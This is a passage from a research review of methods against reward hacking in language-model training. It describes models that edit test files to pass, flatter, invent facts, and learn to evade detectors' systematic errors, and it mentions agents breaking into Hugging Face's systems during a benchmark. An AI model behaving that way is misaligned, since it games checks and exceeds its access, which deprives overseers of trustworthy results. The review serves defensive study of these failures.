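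The damage score is also hard to interpret. It measures how far the proxy reward exceeds the true reward, after each is divided by its starting value, and ignores every moment when the difference is negative. But the difference was negative for most of training, and in the run with the lowest β it reached about −3 million, which suggests that a starting value was close to zero. In addition, β set the strength of the KL penalty during reinforcement learning, so the runs differed in more than their starting policies.

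The explanation is also inconsistent. In the abstract and the measurements, a higher β brings responses closer to the reward model's data, but in the discussion, the conclusion and the diagram of the proposed mechanism, it moves them further away. The mechanism begins with a higher β reducing the variety of the policy's output. However, variety was nearly the same in all three policies, and according to the proof in the appendix, a higher β increases variety.

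### Familiar responses with wrong scores

A reward model can be wrong even about responses like those in its training data. In the BSPO experiments, the reward model misranked about a quarter of the pairs with *supported* responses. BSPO still trains the policy to find the supported responses with the highest proxy scores, and these will include some that the reward model overrates. A flattering answer, for example, can consist entirely of supported tokens. The BSPO paper acknowledges that the method assumes a well-trained reward model.

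Training a reward model on a hack doesn't necessarily correct the score it gives that hack. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) reports that retraining a reward model on hacks found during training did not prevent reward hacking. Bukharin and colleagues had more success with adversarial examples, so the outcome probably depends on the examples and the task. Where retraining fails, a penalty on unfamiliar responses is unlikely to help, because the hacks are now in the training data.

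### Errors in the distance measure

BSPO can wrongly count a response as unsupported because it tests every token. If the tokens below the threshold have a combined probability of 0.1% at each step, a typical 300-token response from the comparison data would have a 26% chance of containing at least one of them and so failing the test.

The opposite error is also possible. A response can be unlike anything in the data even though each token is a plausible continuation of the text before it. For instance, once a text has repeated a sentence several times, a language model may assign a high probability to another repetition.

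Caution can become worse at detecting unfamiliar responses when its predictor becomes more accurate. In one comparison, a larger predictor cut the error on the reward model's internal numbers from 0.242 to 0.127, but accuracy at n = 512 fell from 82.2% to 80.2%. Yu and colleagues suggest that the larger network had also become good at predicting these numbers for unfamiliar responses. A designer therefore can't choose a predictor by its training error alone.

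Caution has also been tested with best-of-n sampling, which applies less optimization pressure than reinforcement learning would. A policy trained against the penalty could learn to write wrong answers that the predictor can easily reproduce.

Unfamiliar prompts are a problem for both methods. If the comparisons contain nothing like a user's question, the reward model may be unable to judge any response reliably. BSPO could then assign the floor value to good and bad answers alike, which would give the policy no reason to prefer the good ones.

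## Penalties for hacks discovered during training

A penalty on unfamiliar responses misses hacks that look ordinary. If designers know what a particular hack looks like, they can penalise it directly. The simplest way is to choose a list of faults to penalise before training starts. More recent methods add to the list, or correct the reward, as the policy finds new hacks.

### Faults named in advance

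Bin Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, trained a language model on multiple-choice medical questions. The model had to reason in a marked section and then choose an answer. Earlier research had found two ways in which models got the reward without following these instructions. Some stated the answer in the reasoning section without any reasoning, and others put their reasoning outside the section. Bin Tarek and Beheshti subtracted a penalty for each fault:

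total reward = w_b × correctness − w_a × answer penalty − w_s × structure penalty

The three w's are weights that the designers tune. To calculate the answer penalty, a program compares the reasoning section with a list of phrases such as "the answer is definitely" and scores its similarity to each one. If the highest score is above a threshold, that score becomes the penalty. The structure penalty is a fixed amount that applies when the model writes too many words before the reasoning section.

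A correct answer in the right format earns 1 for correctness, a wrong answer in the right format earns 0, and a wrong answer in the wrong format earns −1. The published formula gives no value for a correct answer in the wrong format, although that is the case where the hack succeeds.

As in the HACKTRACE experiments, the hack can still increase the reward if the penalty's weight is small. Suppose all the weights are 1 and a correct answer without reasoning has a similarity score of 0.8. That answer still gets a reward of 0.2, while a carefully reasoned wrong answer gets 0. The answer penalty needs a weight above 1.25 to reverse this ranking.

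Bin Tarek and Beheshti report less reward hacking than in their baselines, with good accuracy. Both penalties are easy to inspect, because a designer can see which rule a response broke. But they cover only the two faults, so long reasoning unrelated to the answer and extra text after the reasoning section are not penalized.

### A flat penalty for cheating

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) presents a task in which a program can detect exactly when a model has cheated. The model must combine several given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. It writes its solution in one file, and a second file contains the test. The model can edit both files, so it can also pass by changing the target or the test. The training reward depends mainly on passing the test. The true reward, which the researchers kept out of ordinary training, checks the solution against the original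 problem.

Most of the models Khalifa and colleagues tested didn't cheat until they were trained on examples of cheating. The team fine-tuned models on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, keeping every solution that passed the test. About 1.2% of these, fewer than 200, were cheats. After reinforcement learning, one 7-billion-parameter model cheated on more than 96% of problems.

The researchers then trained this model with a flat penalty, p, for cheating:

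| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| Passes the test with a correct solution | 1 |
| Passes the test by cheating | 1 − p |
| Fails the test | 0 |

Penalties of p = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all brought cheating below 20%, and the larger ones worked better. The model also kept getting better at solving the problems honestly. Instructions that forbade cheating worked faster but damaged the model's ability to do the task. With the strictest wording, its true reward fell to zero.

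The penalty's effect carried over to other programming tasks. On HumanEval, a standard set of coding problems, the share of passing solutions that cheated fell from 0.38 to 0.15 as the penalty increased. On harder problems from LeetCode, it fell from 0.14 to 0.03. The model's rate on HumanEval had been 0.03 before this training, so the penalty prevented about two-thirds of the increase. These figures cover one model, and a language model identified the cheating, though its labels agreed reasonably well with human annotators'.

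It is somewhat surprising that the penalty worked so well, because a cheat still earns more than an honest failure at any p below 1. A policy that cheated only on problems it couldn't solve would score higher than one that never cheated. The penalty may have worked because GRPO, the training method, compares each response with others to the same prompt. With p = 0.5, a cheat scores 0.5, so training discourages it whenever the group's average is higher, which happens when most of the group solves the problem honestly.

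Applying the penalty requires knowing which responses cheated. This is easy in Countdown-Code, because every cheat changes a file and a program can detect the change by comparing the file with the original. Other hacks, such as flattery, leave no such trace. If a designer can check whether every solution is correct during training, the penalty is unnecessary, because training can use the true reward instead.

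Removing the cheating examples from the fine-tuning data worked best. It kept cheating near zero throughout reinforcement learning and gave the highest true reward of any method, about 0.78. The check has to run only once, on a fixed set of examples. But it can't prevent hacks that a policy learns on its own, and two of the eight models that Khalifa and colleagues tested learned to cheat without fine-tuning on o4-mini's solutions.

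### Repairing a reward with human preferences

When no program can recognise a hack, people may still be able to. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues start with a handwritten proxy reward and learn a correction, g, from human preferences:

repaired reward = proxy reward + g

In each round, they train a policy on the current repaired reward. People then compare its behaviour with that of a reference policy, and a neural network learns the correction g from all the comparisons so far. The correction therefore concentrates on whatever the latest policy has learned to exploit.

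Suppose a traffic policy earns 10 points for blocking a motorway on-ramp and 4 for ordinary driving (the numbers are invented), but people prefer the ordinary driving. The network could match this preference by adding 7 points to ordinary driving or subtracting 7 from blocking the ramp. Adding points would also reward any mistakes in the ordinary driving. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore discourage the network from changing the reward of behaviour that people preferred, so it mostly learns to subtract. They also discourage changes where the proxy already ranks the two runs correctly.

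Without these two restrictions, performance was lower and less stable in all four test environments, which were the traffic, pandemic, glucose and tomato tasks that Laidlaw and colleagues also used. Within the available number of comparisons, the full method matched or beat every alternative in each environment, including learning a reward from scratch and penalising drift from the reference policy. It also worked with a reference policy that started from random settings, which would be useless as a baseline for a drift penalty.

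Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that once the policy stops changing between rounds, it is at least as good as the reference policy. Roughly, the argument is:

1. People have already compared this policy's behaviour with the reference policy's, and the repaired reward agrees with all their preferences.
2. The policy is the best one under the repaired reward, so that reward never ranks the reference policy's behaviour above it.
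3. People therefore don't prefer the reference policy's behaviour either.

The proof assumes that people compare every relevant pair of runs and never make mistakes. It also assumes that training finds the best policy for each reward. The experiments used preferences simulated from the true reward instead of human ones, because collecting enough expert judgements would have cost too much.

A repaired reward can still fail later. When the researchers trained policies on it for longer, performance held steady or improved in the traffic and pandemic tasks but eventually got worse in the glucose task.

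### How Dynalize writes new penalties

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* describes Dynalize, which uses language models to find and penalise hacks while training continues:

1. Every five training steps, a large language model, GLM 5.2, reads 32 recent responses, two for each of 16 prompts. It also sees their reward model scores.
2. It looks for faults that the reward model seems to favour, and describes them so that a judge could recognise them in a single response. Each fault must appear in responses to at least two prompts.
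3. A second check discards descriptions that repeat an existing penalty. At most one new penalty joins the list each time.
4. A smaller language model, the judge, checks every training response against the whole list.
5. If none of the sampled responses triggers a penalty, the program removes it from the list.

The reward for each response is

reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties triggered

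Suppose the reward model gives 1.4 to a reply that opens with filler and asks three questions at once, and 0.9 to a plainer reply. If the list contains penalties for both faults and they reduce the first reply's score to 0.4, training favours the plainer one.

The researchers trained a 35-billion-parameter model for 200 steps on each of two tasks, replying to counselling clients and writing short stories. The counselling reward model had learned from psychologists' preferences, and the story reward model from readers' preferences. Benchmark scores took the place of the true reward. The counselling benchmark runs from 1 to 6 and the writing benchmark from 0 to 100. "End" in the table is the average over the last 50 steps:

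| Task and training | Best benchmark score | Benchmark score at end | Reward model score at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 1.00 |
| Counselling, Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.84 | 0.92 |
| Stories, reward model only | 58.9 | 56.0 | 12.19 |
| Stories, Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.8 | 10.93 |

Without penalties, the reward model's score kept rising while the benchmark score fell from its peak. Dynalize ended with lower reward model scores and better benchmark scores. Its final results also beat the best result of ordinary training, so stopping ordinary training at the ideal moment would not have done as well. This is stronger than what Gao and colleagues found for the KL penalty, which had the same effect on the gold score as early stopping. But Dynalize's benchmark scores also fell slightly after their peak, so the penalties may only have slowed the decline.

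### Habits that spread through the responses

The penalties mostly targeted habits that would be harmless in a single response. In counselling, the share of replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60% under ordinary training. With Dynalize, it grew similarly until a penalty that explicitly covered such openings was added, probably the one for conversational filler at step 47. In story writing without penalties, almost every story contained the word "galactic" by the end of training, whatever the prompt.

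By the end of ordinary training, over 90% of counselling replies had at least one of the 20 faults that Dynalize had found. Replies averaged more than four of these faults each, compared with fewer than two under Dynalize. Repeated patterns also spread to the model's reasoning, which the reward model never scored.

About half of Dynalize's gain in counselling came from one of the benchmark's five categories, which rates whether replies sound natural rather than formulaic or repetitive. Dynalize scored 3.66 in that category, compared with 2.52 for ordinary training. The gap in clinical accuracy was much smaller, at 3.73 to 3.54. So the method mainly removed verbal habits, which most of its penalties describe, and improved the substance of the advice less.

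GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and judged the benchmarks, so it may have favoured responses without the faults it had identified. The researchers checked this by having two other language models judge the counselling conversations. Both rated Dynalize higher at the end of training, by 0.46 and 0.64 points, compared with 0.45 for GLM 5.2. The researchers didn't repeat the check for stories, and the counselling comparison covers only one training run of each kind.

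### What the changing list can miss

Dynalize can penalise a hack only after it has appeared in the policy's responses, and only if it appears often enough. If a hack occurs at random in 10% of responses, a sample of 32 has about an 84% chance of containing it under at least two prompts. At 1% of responses, the chance is about 4% per check, or 80% over the 40 checks in a run. At 0.1%, it is only about 2% over the whole run, even if GLM 5.2 recognises every example. Dynalize therefore suits habits that spread gradually, but would be a poor defence against a rare but serious hack.

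Removing a penalty can let an old fault return. In story writing, a penalty for excessive length was added at step 25 and had to be added again at step 45.

Several similar penalties can also apply to the same fault. Five of the 20 counselling penalties describe unrequested explanations of how a symptom or technique works, even though GLM 5.2 had instructions to avoid duplicates. If three of these are active, a response with one such explanation can lose 1.5 points instead of 0.5. A policy trained this way may learn to leave out even useful explanations.

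The weight of 0.5 has less effect if the reward model's scores vary widely. The researchers used the same weight for both tasks and report no tests of others, though one reward model's scores ended near 1 and the other's near 12. Judging every response also adds computation, even though GLM 5.2 can write penalties in the background.

### Detectors with random errors

The judge in Dynalize and the file comparison in Countdown-Code are both detectors. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied what makes a detector useful during training. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on programming problems with a loophole that let it replace the real tests with its own. Passing the tests earned 3 points, and code that could run earned 0.5, so a successful hack earned 3.5.

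The researchers compared real detectors, a language model and a classifier that reads the policy's internal activity, with two simulated ones. The simulated detectors gave the correct label for each response but flipped it at random, one 10% of the time and the other 30%. The simulated detectors matched or beat real detectors of equal or higher accuracy, both at reducing hacking and at preserving the policy's ability to solve problems.

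A comparison of average rewards helps to explain why. When hacking took off, the model could solve about 35% of the problems. The paper's figures fit a penalty of 3 points for each flagged response. With a detector that is right 90% of the time:

- **Hacking:** 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8
- **Trying to solve the problem:** 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

The last term in the second line accounts for honest attempts that the detector flags by mistake. Trying earns more reward, so the policy has an incentive to keep trying.

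More generally, honest attempts pay better if

penalty × (share of hacks flagged − share of honest attempts flagged) > advantage of hacking before penalties

Here the advantage is 3.5 − 1.55 = 1.95. The 90% detector gives 3 × 0.8 = 2.4, which is enough. The 70% detector gives 3 × 0.4 = 1.2, so it would need a penalty of about 4.9 points. Its good results against the real detectors may therefore mostly reflect how badly those detectors performed.

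The formula also suggests that easier problems reduce hacking, because a policy that solves more of them has less to gain from it. Wong and colleagues found that, without a detector, all training runs on their standard problems led to hacking, but only 60% of runs on an easier set did.

Unlike random errors, the systematic errors of real detectors give a policy a pattern to exploit, so it can learn to hack without being flagged. If this lowers the share of hacks flagged from 90% to 60%, for example, the average reward for hacking rises from 0.8 to 1.7, which is more than honest attempts earn. A detector's accuracy before training is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work during training.

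Four language models detected hacks about equally well in a test before training, but the more capable ones tended to stay more accurate during training. Policies trained with GLM 5.1 as the detector ended up solving 19.4% of the test problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained with Qwen3 235B.

Using several detectors may help less than expected because language models used as judges seem to share weaknesses, much as reward models in an ensemble do. In runs where the training detector's accuracy fell by 43%, the accuracy of three detectors that the policy had not been trained against also fell, by 30–34%.

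A larger penalty can make up for a weaker detector, up to a point. Heavier penalties generally reduced hacking in these experiments. But in the most extreme setting, where the penalty rose with the detector's score and its weight was twice the reward for correct code, 40% of the runs broke down, and the models in those runs gave almost only wrong answers.

Wong and colleagues also applied their lessons to two other tasks. In one, a model wrote short biographies and could raise its reward by inventing facts. The original language-model detector had no effect. With a more capable detector, a lower threshold for flagging responses and easier examples, the hacking rate was 86 percentage points lower than in training without a detector. In the other, a medical chatbot got partial credit for agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. The same changes reduced this behaviour to the level of a model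 trained without that incentive. The experiments used only one small model, and the researchers knew in advance which loopholes to look for.

### Can penalties keep up with new hacks?

A general objection to all these methods is that a penalty is itself a proxy, so adding one only creates a new imperfect reward. Longer and more open-ended tasks offer more ways to exploit that reward, and more powerful training searches for them more thoroughly. On this view, hacks will eventually appear faster than people can fix them one at a time.

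Automating the fixes may delay this, but it doesn't remove the shortage of information. A policy can get as many scores as it needs from a reward model, while the reward model and the judge depend on limited evidence about what people want, especially in doubtful cases.

The Dynalize researchers found some direct evidence for this objection. They used the hacks found in counselling to create about 15,000 new comparisons, in which the preferred response triggered no penalties, and added them to the reward model's original 30,000. Retraining left the model's accuracy on test data about the same (78.6% compared with 78.5% before). When they trained a policy with the retrained model and no penalties, the benchmark score rose and then fell again.

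With the retrained reward model, Dynalize found penalties that were mostly different from the first set. One penalized closing a conversation with a reply as short as "Night." Many of the original penalties had targeted long-windedness, so the new comparisons may have taught the reward model to overvalue brevity.

An imperfect reward can still be better than the original. The objection is strongest for unlimited optimisation, but developers train for a limited time and can choose which version of the model to keep. Within 200 steps, Dynalize produced better models than the original reward did at any point.

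The objection also assumes that the reward's errors form a pattern the policy can exploit. Wong and colleagues' simulated detector made random errors 10% of the time, yet honest attempts still had the higher average reward. No real detector makes purely random errors, but the result suggests that designers can benefit from making errors harder to predict, even if they can't eliminate them.

Some serious hacks are easy to recognise. Wong and colleagues cite a case in which agents from an internal OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while working on a cybersecurity benchmark. A capable judge that saw the agents' actions would probably have recognised the break-in as unacceptable. In such cases the designers already know what behaviour they don't want, and the problem is making the reward penalise it.

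It is unknown whether automatic penalties could keep up with new hacks during much longer training, and the two Dynalize runs give conflicting evidence. In story writing, GLM 5.2 found six faults in the first 50 steps and two in the last 50. In counselling, it added six penalties in the first 50 steps and six more in the last 50, though some of the later ones closely resembled earlier ones.
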